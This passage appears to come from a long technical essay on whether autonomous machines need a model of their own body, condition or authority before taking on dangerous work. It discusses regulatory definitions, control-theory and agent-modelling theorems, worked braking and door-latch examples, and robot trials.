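# Do autonomous systems need a model of themselves for high-stakes tasks?

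## Self-models, reactive control and delegated decisions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it runs, with little or no human direction. Driverless cars, uncrewed aircraft, warehouse robots and some software agents are examples, and several of these can kill or injure people. Engineers and theorists disagree about what such a system needs before anyone should trust it with dangerous work. One view is that it needs a self-model, meaning information about its own body, condition, abilities or authority that it uses to predict or choose what it does. The fullest version of this view adds that the system must decide on somebody's behalf, within limits that person has set. The opposing view is that good sensors, fast reactions and a well-chosen place of operation are enough.

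Regulators now have to take at least an implicit position on whether autonomous systems need self-models. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles' performance after deployment. A competent human driver has a rough sense of how well her car is braking today, how tired she is and whose instructions she is following. A performance standard does not settle whether a machine needs some counterpart of that knowledge to drive as well as she does.

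The problem also arises with slow machines. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) consider a robot that parks cars for their owners. They remark that customers and regulators could fairly ask whether it would discover a child left in the car or a dog underneath it, and what it would do next. Discovering the child depends mostly on sensors. What the robot does next also depends on what it can do and what its owners have permitted, and here the two views begin to differ.

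### Autonomy as delegation and autonomy as absence

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, included both of the disputed conditions in its definition of autonomy. It defined autonomy as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act only within set bounds. A delegated decision is a choice that the system's principal, the person or body whose authority it uses, leaves to the system within stated limits. The Board also required an autonomous system to develop and select courses of action based on its understanding of "the world, itself, and the situation". Under this definition, a system governed by fixed rules that permit no deviation is automated rather than autonomous.

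The Board's reasons for the knowledge condition come from the environments in which armed forces operate. Unlike a warehouse operator, a military unit often can neither arrange its surroundings to suit its robots nor leave the hard cases to people. It also faces an adversary who is trying to make its machines fail, so the Board worried about what it called high-regret outcomes. It listed a lack of self-awareness among the barriers to trust. Self-awareness in this sense could be as simple as reading the battery level or as subtle as detecting that the system is operating outside the assumptions of its design. The machine also has to adapt to what it detects.

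The Board allowed less delegation than the word "autonomy" suggests. It expected most autonomous combat systems to act under the instructions and direct oversight of a field commander, and it reserved to humans the right to change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement. It observed that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense. The Board required self-knowledge but took a modest view of the judgement machines need, and it thought general intelligence unnecessary for many valuable applications of limited scope. It gave reasons and examples for the self-knowledge requirement, but the requirement is still a stipulation about what counts as autonomous. A machine that fails to meet it may still do dangerous work safely.

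Other definitions omit the principal. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) calls an agent autonomous if it can pursue and achieve several coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, even as its environment varies. He divides this capacity into five functions: interpreting sensor data, keeping a model of the environment up to date, choosing among goals, planning, and adjusting all of these through learning and reasoning. Harel and colleagues use nearly the same five and require that the system perform them with little or no intervention from humans or other systems. Neither list mentions permission, so a robot that left its owner without permission and pursued its own goals would still count as autonomous.

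Sifakis does include a form of self-model, though, for agents that have a body. Such an agent has one model of its external environment and another of its internal environment, the objects under its exclusive control, and its planner uses both together. Harel and colleagues count batteries, processors and communication equipment as part of the internal environment. For a chess-playing robot, by contrast, Sifakis considers only the difficulty of its goals and its planning relevant. On these accounts, a self-model seems to be a component that some tasks require, whereas the Board included it in the definition of autonomy.

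SAE International, the car industry's standards body, avoids the word "autonomous". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that roboticists long used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, and that looser usage later made it a synonym for "automated". SAE International objects that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. It adds that a vehicle that depends on outside communication for important functions should be called "cooperative". Its own terms describe who performs which part of the driving.

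### Four kinds of self-model

A self-model can contain several kinds of information, and an argument that a system needs one kind may not show that it needs another. A model of the body records the machine's width and weight, where its sensors sit, and how it moves when its motors turn. A delivery van needs something like this to choose between two gaps in traffic.

A model of current condition and abilities records what the system's body can do at the moment. For example, it may record that the battery is at 20 per cent, that one camera is dirty, or that the software was never trained on snow. A van's condition can change within an hour, while the model of its body may stay correct for years.

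A model of the system's place in the situation records the system's role in what is happening around it. For example, a stationary driverless car may be blocking an ambulance. Even if its sensors detect the ambulance accurately and its diagnostics find no faults, the car will respond badly unless some part of its software connects the car's position with the ambulance's lack of progress.

A model of authority records what the principal has permitted, who may change those permissions, and which choices the system must hand back. In an example from Harel and colleagues, the owner of a chemical plant might want a delivery vehicle to pass a stop sign, carefully, when the delivery is very urgent, but the vehicle's manufacturer may have programmed it to always obey the law in order to limit liability. Measurements of the vehicle or the plant would not determine which instruction takes priority.

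The separation between authority and the other kinds has an older source in an April 2004 workshop on computers that represent themselves, held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* describes two selves, one that makes promises and commitments in a community of agents and one that observes and controls its own internal processes. Humans have both, but the report treats them as conceptually distinct, so engineers could build one without the other. A drone might estimate its remaining flight time very accurately without representing whose orders it carries out, and a software agent with no body might hold a precise list of its permissions.

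Self-models also differ in how much a system can do with them. The workshop report distinguishes explicit self-awareness from self-monitoring. A system with explicit self-awareness has a full self-model, covering its history, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that it can use in general reasoning and communicate. A system with self-monitoring purposively checks and corrects its internal processes, but may have no general reasoning; the report gives operating systems and insects as examples. Self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify one's actions, is a separate capacity that doesn't require a full self-model.

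John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used a fish to illustrate what an explicit self-model adds. Amir and colleagues repeat his observation that a fish cannot review its past swimming, while it is not swimming, to do better next time, and cannot take instruction from a more experienced fish. A self-aware swimming robot could do both. The fish already swims very well without these abilities, so its limitation is in deliberate improvement and instruction rather than in swimming safely now.

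The workshop report also states that adaptivity and robustness do not necessarily require explicit self-awareness, or even general reasoning, although many researchers expected that systems would need self-awareness to become much more robust than those of their day. There was already some experimental support for the value of a more limited kind of self-awareness. Researchers at the University of Maryland had built a loop that watches for departures from expectation, assesses the type of anomaly and starts a remedy. Standard reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from rewards, tend to recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. In one study, they did significantly better with even a minimal version of the loop, which did not need a detailed account of the system's own history.

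Here "self-model" means anything from a battery reading that changes what the machine does to a representation of itself that the machine can reason about. The claim that dangerous work requires a self-model is therefore easy to defend if a simple one counts and much harder if it must be sophisticated. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people using the term in these different senses.

A world model is information a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its actions. For example, to predict whether its car will collide with another in three seconds, a program needs a world model to estimate the other car's motion and a self-model to estimate its own car's braking. The two models are easy to confuse because such predictions use both, but they can fail separately. A program may forecast the other car's path perfectly and still be wrong about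 its own brakes.

The question here is what information a machine holds and how it uses that information, not whether the machine is conscious. A program can store and use a figure for its own battery charge whether or not it has subjective experience, and Amir and colleagues themselves say machines do not have to be self-aware in the ways humans are.

### Reactive systems

A policy is the programmed or learned rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In a reactive system, the policy uses current sensor readings, with little memory and no prediction. The standard example is the household thermostat, which Sifakis describes as a controller with two modes that switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. Its surroundings consist of a room and a heater, and its inputs need no interpretation. He classes it as automated because an explicit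 controller serves a fixed set of goals. The thermostat does not predict how fast the room will warm up, and a simple one will keep signalling for heat after the heating element has burnt out.

Reactive rules can also protect lives. An emergency braking program can calculate the time to collision by dividing the distance to the obstacle ahead by the speed at which the car is approaching it, then brake fully when that time falls below a threshold. It doesn't need a map or an explanation of why the obstacle is there, and it can respond much faster than a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for building whole robots on reactive principles. A reactive policy can also be complex or learned, such as a neural network that maps each camera image directly to a steering angle.

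The right threshold depends on the car's brakes. A car that travels at speed *v* and slows at a constant rate *a* covers a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, it must therefore start braking while the time to collision is still at least *v*/(2*a*). At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the limit is about 0.94 seconds. If the brakes manage only 3 metres per second every second, the limit is 2.5 seconds. An engineer who sets the threshold at one second has therefore assumed good brakes. One could call that number a fragment of a self-model, but only the engineer has a model of the brakes. The car applies a constant that was right on the day of the test, does not use it to predict its own stopping distance, and cannot revise it when the brakes change.

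### Operating domains and the safe stop

Those who favour reactive control answer changes of this kind by keeping the machine where its constants remain true. A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as particular roads, weather, speeds and hours, for which its makers designed it and in which they or a regulator allow it to run. One example from SAE International is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

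The operating domain is half of any description of a driverless system in SAE International's scheme. The other half is the level of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5:

- At Level 0 a person does all the driving.
- At Level 1 the system steers or controls the speed.
- At Level 2 the system does both, and the driver supervises.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
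- At Level 4 it needs no such person within its domain.
- At Level 5 it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

Emergency braking falls outside the levels, because it intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

The levels describe a division of labour and specify little about the machine's internal workings. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have operated at Level 4 for decades. But the division of labour does bear on self-models, because a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided when something breaks. This is the safe state, usually a stop, for a vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip.

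SAE International illustrates the difference with a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left. At Level 2, the human driver notices the drift and corrects it. At Level 4, the driving system has to detect and correct the drift, then continue in a reduced mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Without a driver to notice the fault, the system must get information about the car's condition some other way. This is a limited argument for self-monitoring, the thin kind of self-model. SAE International's document imposes no requirements, and manufacturers assign levels according to their design intentions, with no conclusive test to verify them. The example therefore shows how engineers expect to divide the work between driver and system, but not whether cars that divide it this way crash less often.

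### What "need" means: a car with fading brakes

Saying that a system "needs" a model of itself can mean two different things. A simple calculation shows the difference, using brakes that lose force when they overheat. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second on a level road and slows at a constant rate once the brakes act. The calculation ignores reaction time, which would add 15 metres to the stopping distance for every second of delay.

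With good brakes (8 m/s²), the car stops in 15²/16, or about 14 metres. With faded brakes (3 m/s²), it needs 15²/6, or 37.5 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead, the car just stops in time with good brakes, but with faded brakes it reaches her at almost 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h.

The car could instead keep an estimate, *a*, of the deceleration its brakes can produce. Each time it brakes, its software compares the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it measured and updates *a*. It then chooses the highest speed at which it could still stop within 14 metres, which is the square root of 2 × *a* × 14. That speed is 15 metres per second while the brakes are good and about 9.2 after they fade, so the car slows down only when it has to.

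A reactive car with no information about its brakes can be equally safe. Its designers find out how bad the brakes may become and cap its speed at 9.2 metres per second at all times. A 10-kilometre journey then takes 18 minutes, compared with 11 for the other car when its brakes are sound. If "need" means that no car can be safe without a self-model, the slow car is a counterexample. The example is much weaker evidence against the second claim, that a car needs a self-model to be safe at a speed that makes it worth running.

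The self-model's value depends on how much the braking varies. The reactive car's speed, as a share of the other car's, is the square root of the ratio of the worst braking to the best. With a worst case of 3 and a best case of 8, that is 61 per cent. If the worst case were 7, it would be 94 per cent, and few operators would pay for an elaborate estimator to recover the difference. An operator can narrow the variation by inspecting the brakes every night and keeping the cars off long descents. The car can then do without knowledge of its brakes, because the mechanics have it and the choice of operating domain takes it into account.

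The estimating car is not always the safer one. If its brakes have faded since it last used them, it is relying on an old figure and driving at 15 metres per second when it should be doing 9.2. The slow car is safer in that case, but only if its designers found the true worst case. If the brakes weaken to 2 m/s², it will need 21 metres to stop from its supposedly safe speed, and its software will not respond. A cheap intermediate design adds a thermometer to the brakes and a rule that caps the speed above a certain temperature. This rule is both reactive and self-monitoring. It deals with heat but not with a leak of brake fluid, which an estimate based on measured slowing would pick up the next time the car braked.

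The slow car's solution also works only for machines that can make themselves safer by slowing down. A car can crawl or stop, but an aeroplane that flies too slowly falls, and a military vehicle that stops under fire may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. The argument for giving a machine information about its own state is stronger when no cautious fallback is safe and an opponent is trying to create conditions outside the designers' worst case. The Defense Science Board had these conditions in mind.

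Finally, both cars follow a limit that a person set. That person decided that a car on this road must always be able to stop within 14 metres, and so accepted the risk to a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead. The reactive car leaves the factory with both the limit and the resulting speed fixed. The estimating car receives the limit and works out the speed itself, which makes the choice of speed a delegated decision in the Board's sense. It can do this without any representation of who set the limit or why. It would need one only if it had to judge when the limit should be overridden, for instance when a bleeding passenger asks it to hurry.

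## Theorems on when a capable agent must contain a model

The speed-capped car is safe with no information about its brakes, so nobody can prove that every safe machine contains a self-model. Mathematicians can still prove that any agent that performs well enough on a given range of tasks must hold certain information. The best-known early result of this kind dates from 1970 and the latest from 2026. These results all concern the agent's model of its environment and use different definitions of a model, so extending them to self-models requires a separate argument.

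### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcomes as uniform as possible. Formally, it minimises their entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when the outcome is always the same. This standard doesn't require the outcomes to be pleasant, so a boiler that holds a house at exactly 5 °C all winter counts as a perfect regulator.

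Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives response A and sometimes response B to the same state. If A and B lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make its outcomes more uniform by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, using both adds needless complexity. Removing the variation in either case leaves one response per state, which is a mapping from the system to the regulator. Conant and Ashby called such a mapping a model and concluded that there was no point in designing a regulator without first building a model.

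Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than its title suggests in two ways. First, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. A regulator that alternates at random between two equally good responses does just as well, but it is not a mapping from the system's states to responses. Second, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the mapping may give the same response to every state. If the best way to regulate a pipe is to leave its valve open, a valve stuck open is a model of the pipe in Conant and Ashby's sense, although nobody could use it to predict anything.

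The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham set out in 1976, is a related result in control theory that is more specific about what the controller contains. If a controller must completely cancel a persistent disturbance, even when the machine it controls differs slightly from its description, it has to include a component that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. For example, when a car on cruise control climbs a long hill, it settles slightly below the set speed if the extra throttle depends only on the current speed error, because with no error there would be no extra throttle to hold it against the slope. If the controller instead adds up the error over time, the running total grows until the throttle balances the hill and then stays constant, as the pull of the slope does. This running total is the internal model. It represents only a steady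 push, so the controller cannot distinguish a hill from a headwind or a dragging brake.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Researchers in artificial life have built and simulated many simple lifelike machines that perform their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that held for every good regulator and still accounted for these machines. In their set-up, the agent has an internal state that determines its action, and a rule that updates the state when a sensor reading arrives. The environment changes in response to the action and returns the reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

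For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The thermostat switches the heater off at a reading of 21 °C or more, switches it on at 19 °C or less, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, it warms to 20 and then 21, where the heater switches off. It then cools to 20 and 19, where the heater switches on and the cycle repeats. Only four combinations of heater state and temperature occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. If success means staying between 18 and 22 °C, this collection is closed and successful, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

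An observer can now use the collection to assign beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. If the thermostat believes "19 or 20" with the heater on and then reads 21, the room must be at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the correct temperature. A perfect reasoner would have remembered the exact temperature, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as its beliefs never exclude the truth.

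Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs under which its goal is always met. The proof is short once the definitions are in place. The collection is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently, it is non-empty exactly when the agent has a coherent belief in at least one state, and it lies within the successful combinations exactly when every belief implies success. The result holds for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and the authors do not think it is obvious how to extend it to chance events.

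Because the result covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door is somewhere in the set of positions where doorstops work. At the other extreme, a detective eliminating suspects has beliefs that change in detail as evidence comes in. Most reactive machines lie in between, because they rely partly on their own changing state and partly on how their surroundings happen to behave. The speed-capped car is close to the doorstop. An observer may credit it with the belief that its brakes can always slow it by 3 metres per second every second, but nothing that happens to the car will change that belief, not even brake failure.

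The beliefs also depend as much on the observer as on the machine, since an observer with a different idea of success could attribute different ones. So the theorem cannot distinguish machines that need a rich model from machines that don't. Virgo and colleagues accept this and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start from a model.

### Recovering the environment from an agent's choices

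Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, define a model more strictly. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability *P*. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error. They assume that the agent sees the current state in full, the probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption is standard in the field, but it excludes irreversible accidents, which are a main reason people fear dangerous machines.

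The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal made of *n* of these in sequence has depth *n*, and a goal may also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so the robot's choice gives information about those likelihoods.

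Competence enters through a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.25 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how its makers trained it, except that it doesn't choose at random. They prove that, for *n* greater than 1, anyone who can question such an agent about its choices can compute an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability with

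|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals (larger *n*) or comes closer to perfection (smaller δ). When δ is small and *n* is large, the error scales roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if it satisfies the bound for long enough goals.

#### A door with a stiff latch

A two-state environment is enough to show the method. A door is open or closed, and a robot can push or pull. Pulling an open door always closes it, and pushing an open door or pulling a closed one changes nothing. The latch is stiff, so pushing the closed door opens it with probability 0.7. An examiner wants to find this probability by questioning the robot.

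The door starts open, and the examiner sets a goal that involves a first action followed by ten attempts to push the closed door open. The robot can meet the goal either by pushing first and then succeeding in at most *k* attempts, or by pulling first and then succeeding in more than *k*. The first action commits the robot to one alternative but doesn't affect the ten attempts. The goal has a depth of 21, with two sub-goals for each attempt and one for the first action. The examiner sets the goal again with different values of *k* and records only the first action each time.

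| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | First action of a perfect robot | First actions allowed if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | pull | pull |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | pull | either |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | push | either |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | push | push |

The perfect robot switches from pulling to pushing at *k* = 7, so the examiner divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability at 0.7. This estimate is exact, but the formula allows an error of about 0.14 for *P* = 0.7, *n* = 21 and δ = 0. A robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. The permitted error for this robot is about 0.20. With a thousand attempts, the permitted error for the perfect robot falls to about 0.014.

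The examiner learned how the door behaves from the robot's first actions alone, without anyone carrying out the ten attempts, so the information was already in the robot's policy. That policy might be a planning program or an enormous table with a row for every combination of history and goal. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have proved the model is there, not that the agent uses it to plan. They present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model, but a fixed set of reactive rules that met the regret bound would also satisfy the theorem. Those rules would have to contain a minimum amount of information about the world, but the machine may or may not make predictions while it runs.

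The guarantee is weakest for rare events. Suppose the closed door jams once in a thousand pushes, and the examiner asks about jams in a series of a hundred. The chance of no jam at all is about 90 per cent, so the perfect robot always bets on few jams. A robot built to assume that jams are impossible would give the same answers. To bring the permitted error down to half the true probability, the examiner would need a robot competent at goals about 8,000 sub-goals deep. Less capable agents need to learn only the more common transitions, as Richens and colleagues note, but the uncommon ones may matter most in dangerous work.

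#### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula gives no useful limit at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents they call myopic, whose goals must all be met by the very next state. Even a perfect myopic agent's choices place no limit on what any transition probability could be. For example, in an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Similarly, if the door robot's only task is to open the door now, it has to push rather than pull, whether the chance of success is 0.7 or 0.1.

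This theorem comes closest to justifying reactive machines. It applies to the braking rule from the earlier section if that rule only has to choose the better of two actions at the current moment. But having myopic goals is different from having a reactive mechanism. A thermostat is reactive but keeps a room warm for years, and a planning program may be given only immediate goals. A perfect myopic agent must also know which action is most promising for each goal, though it need not know how promising that action is.

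#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction on one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents at each amount. For goals at a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals and so broke the worst-case regret bound, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average. But each agent had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiment supports the extraction method without giving evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

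### Randomised agents and hidden states

Real machines rarely observe everything, and some act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomised agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin at the first step of every either-or goal, and then acts well, always achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success without needing to know the probability in question. When δ is below one half, the examiner can look at which first action the agent favours, and the error still falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, though with larger constants.

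For environments with hidden states, Cifuentes proves that an agent that satisfies the bound must encode the transition probabilities even if every state looks identical to it. This holds because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. An agent can wander at random until it happens to reach the closed door and push, repeat this again and again, and achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. It uses its knowledge only to make its first choice. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. A driverless car can't rely on random wandering to reach its destination, so this version of the theorem is less informative about cars than its title suggests.

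Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must master. The door goals combine many sequences, one for each order in which successes and failures could occur, but testing the agent on goals with just two sequences is enough. One such goal sets one success against a run of *m* failures. With these goals the error falls faster, as log *n*/*n*, although an imperfect agent must again have δ below one half. The agent therefore does not need to be competent at "any task", but it must still be competent at long goals designed to reveal probabilities.

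### What an agent has to remember

All these versions vary the goals but keep the environment's probabilities the same, whereas a fault changes the effects of actions while the goal remains. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In the 2024 proof the agent is told which change has occurred, but a machine with a fault often has to find out for itself.

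*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that faces one of several hidden conditions, which is chosen before each episode and then stays fixed. The agent sees the state of its surroundings and keeps a memory computed from its history, and its action depends only on its memory and its goal. Suppose that two hidden conditions lead any near-optimal agent through the same visible state, and that no action there is good under both. An agent that is near-optimal under both conditions must then reach that state with a different memory under each.

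In the proof, a near-optimal agent must almost always take the right action under each of two conditions. The right actions don't overlap, but the goal and the visible state are the same, so only a difference in memory can explain the difference in behaviour. The overlap between the two distributions of memories is at most the sum of two terms, one for each condition. Each term is the agent's shortfall from the best value, divided by the product of the chance ρ of reaching the shared state, the discount γ*ᵗ* on rewards that come after *t* steps, and the gap in value between good and bad actions. If the agent always reaches the state, the discount is 0.9, the gap is 1 and the shortfall is 0.09, each term is 0.1 and the distributions overlap by at most 20 per cent.

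Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where a corridor ends in a fork. The agent must go to the upper or lower exit, as instructed, but in half of the episodes the effects of its "up" and "down" commands are swapped, and nothing tells it so. An agent that commits to a guess succeeds half the time. They trained eight copies of each of several designs:

- The design without memory succeeded in 19 per cent of trials, because it often dithered at the fork until time ran out.
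- A design that saw a window of three recent steps, including its own actions, succeeded in 88 per cent.
- Two designs with a learned recurrent memory succeeded in 75 and 78 per cent.
- A memoryless design that was told whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time.

Predictions of the state of the controls from the agents' internal activity were no better than chance on a first visit to the fork, whatever the design, because walking along the corridor reveals nothing about vertical commands. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the predictions were right at least 97 per cent of the time for the designs with memory and 50 per cent for the one without. Strictly, no agent can meet the theorem's conditions on the first visit, because the theorem compares it with an agent that is wired for the correct condition from the start, but the later visits still fit the reasoning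 well. The success rates are noisier. A recurrent design that was told about the controls managed only 78 per cent, so some failures came from difficulties in training rather than missing information.

A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues is about predicting the effects of actions rather than distinguishing conditions. If an agent's memory is sufficient to estimate the value of each action for a rich enough set of test goals, one can decode from it approximately what each action would do next. Near-optimal behaviour alone doesn't guarantee such a memory. In the grid, the agent needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact.

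### From the environment to the agent's own body

The transition probabilities of Richens and colleagues combine the effects of the agent's body and the world. The figure of 0.7 depends on both the stiffness of the latch and the strength of the robot's arm, and an examiner who extracts it cannot tell how much each contributes. As long as the arm never changes, the robot does not need a separate figure for it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explicitly makes the usual simplifying assumption of one fixed body. Zhu notes that a researcher can relax this assumption by adding a variable for the body, on which the sensors, actions and effects then depend.

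Once the body can change, how the theorems apply depends on whether the designer includes that change in the environment's state. If the state includes whether the arm is strong or weak, and the robot can observe this, a robot that satisfies the regret bound must encode the probability that the door opens for each arm condition, as well as the probability that the arm weakens. This information about the robot's own condition shapes its choices, so it is a self-model in the sense used here, although the mathematics does not distinguish it from information about the door. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which holds only if the robot can get its arm repaired, so permanent faults are not covered. If the designer leaves the arm out of the state, the probability that the door opens changes as the arm wears, which violates the assumption of constant probabilities.

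The memory theorem applies better to a hidden, lasting fault. Yamin and colleagues describe the swapped commands as a property of the environment, but an engineer could equally describe them as crossed wires in the agent. On that reading, their result comes closest to proving a need for a self-model. If two conditions of a machine's body require incompatible actions in situations that look the same, a machine that does well in both must carry information that distinguishes them.

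In the fading-brakes example, whether the good actions are incompatible depends on what counts as failure. If only safety counts, a low speed is acceptable whether the brakes are good or faded, so the sets of good actions overlap and the theorem doesn't apply. The speed-capped car relies on this overlap. If a longer journey also counts as a serious failure, the sets no longer overlap, and the car needs to distinguish the two conditions. Some bodies may increase the overlap without any loss of speed, as with the brittle-star robot that keeps moving after it loses arms. A designer can also fit a sensor that reports the fault directly. The memoryless agent that was told about the swapped controls succeeded every time, so under the theorem an agent needs the information but not an elaborate way of inferring it.

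Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, but the beliefs that an observer can attribute to the animal are still about its environment. An observer can attribute beliefs about the brakes only by drawing the agent's boundary so that the brakes lie outside it, and the theorem leaves that boundary to the observer.

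None of these results shows that a capable agent must contain a model of authority. In Richens and colleagues' set-up, the agent is given a goal and its success is its chance of achieving it, so it has no occasion to refuse a goal or check who set it. In Yamin and colleagues' set-up, the hidden condition can change what actions do, but not how much their results are worth. That excludes cases such as an owner withdrawing permission to enter a building, where the door still opens as before but the value of opening it has changed.

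### Whether driving in one city is general enough

A taxi service within one city involves only shallow goals, as Richens and colleagues measure depth. "Eventually reach the station" has depth 1. Their main theorem gives no useful limit at that depth, and their theorem about myopic agents covers only goals for the next step, so neither settles whether an agent that can merely get to any address must contain a model. Picking up a passenger, dropping her off and returning to the depot has depth 3. At that depth, even for a perfect agent, the main theorem permits an error of 0.5 in the estimated probability of an event whose true probability is 0.5, so the estimate could be anything from 0 to 1.

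Safety requirements make the goals longer but not necessarily more varied. "Never hit anyone" is naturally written with "always", which is not among the three time conditions that Richens and colleagues allow. A designer could instead write it as a sequence of thousands of moments, each without a collision. But a shuttle on an enclosed track could meet that goal by following a fixed timetable, and an observer could recover few probabilities from its behaviour. The proof requires an agent that chooses well between alternatives across many cases, and longer goals help only because they make those choices more finely graded.

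Ordinary traffic involves some choices of this kind. A car behind a parked van can wait or go round it, and a car that chooses well across many streets and hours must encode something about how often each option succeeds. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough for their result, although they haven't identified one that resembles driving. For now, the theorem supports the claim that a machine with general judgement needs a world model, but it doesn't show whether a car needs one if its operating domain excludes most of the hard choices.

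The memory theorem requires much less generality. It needs only one goal and one visible situation in which the right action depends on something no longer visible. City driving contains such situations, as when a driverless car moved after losing sight of a police officer. The road can look the same whether no officer was ever there or one has just stepped behind a van with a hand raised. The car then has to remember a fact about the road and its own standing instructions, not the state of its brakes. An operator who inspects the cars every night can remove many physical conditions that would require incompatible actions, but can't find out in advance where an officer will stand.

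## Robots tested with and without a model of their own bodies

Even when a theorem proves that a machine needs certain information to succeed, only a trial can show how well a particular machine copes without it. Roboticists have run such trials since the 1980s, mostly on walking robots, and usually by damaging the robots to see whether they recover.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks argued for leaving the model out. When he began building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1980s, a typical robot sensed the room, built a map, planned a route and only then moved. This was slow, and if someone crossed the room in the meantime, the plan became obsolete.

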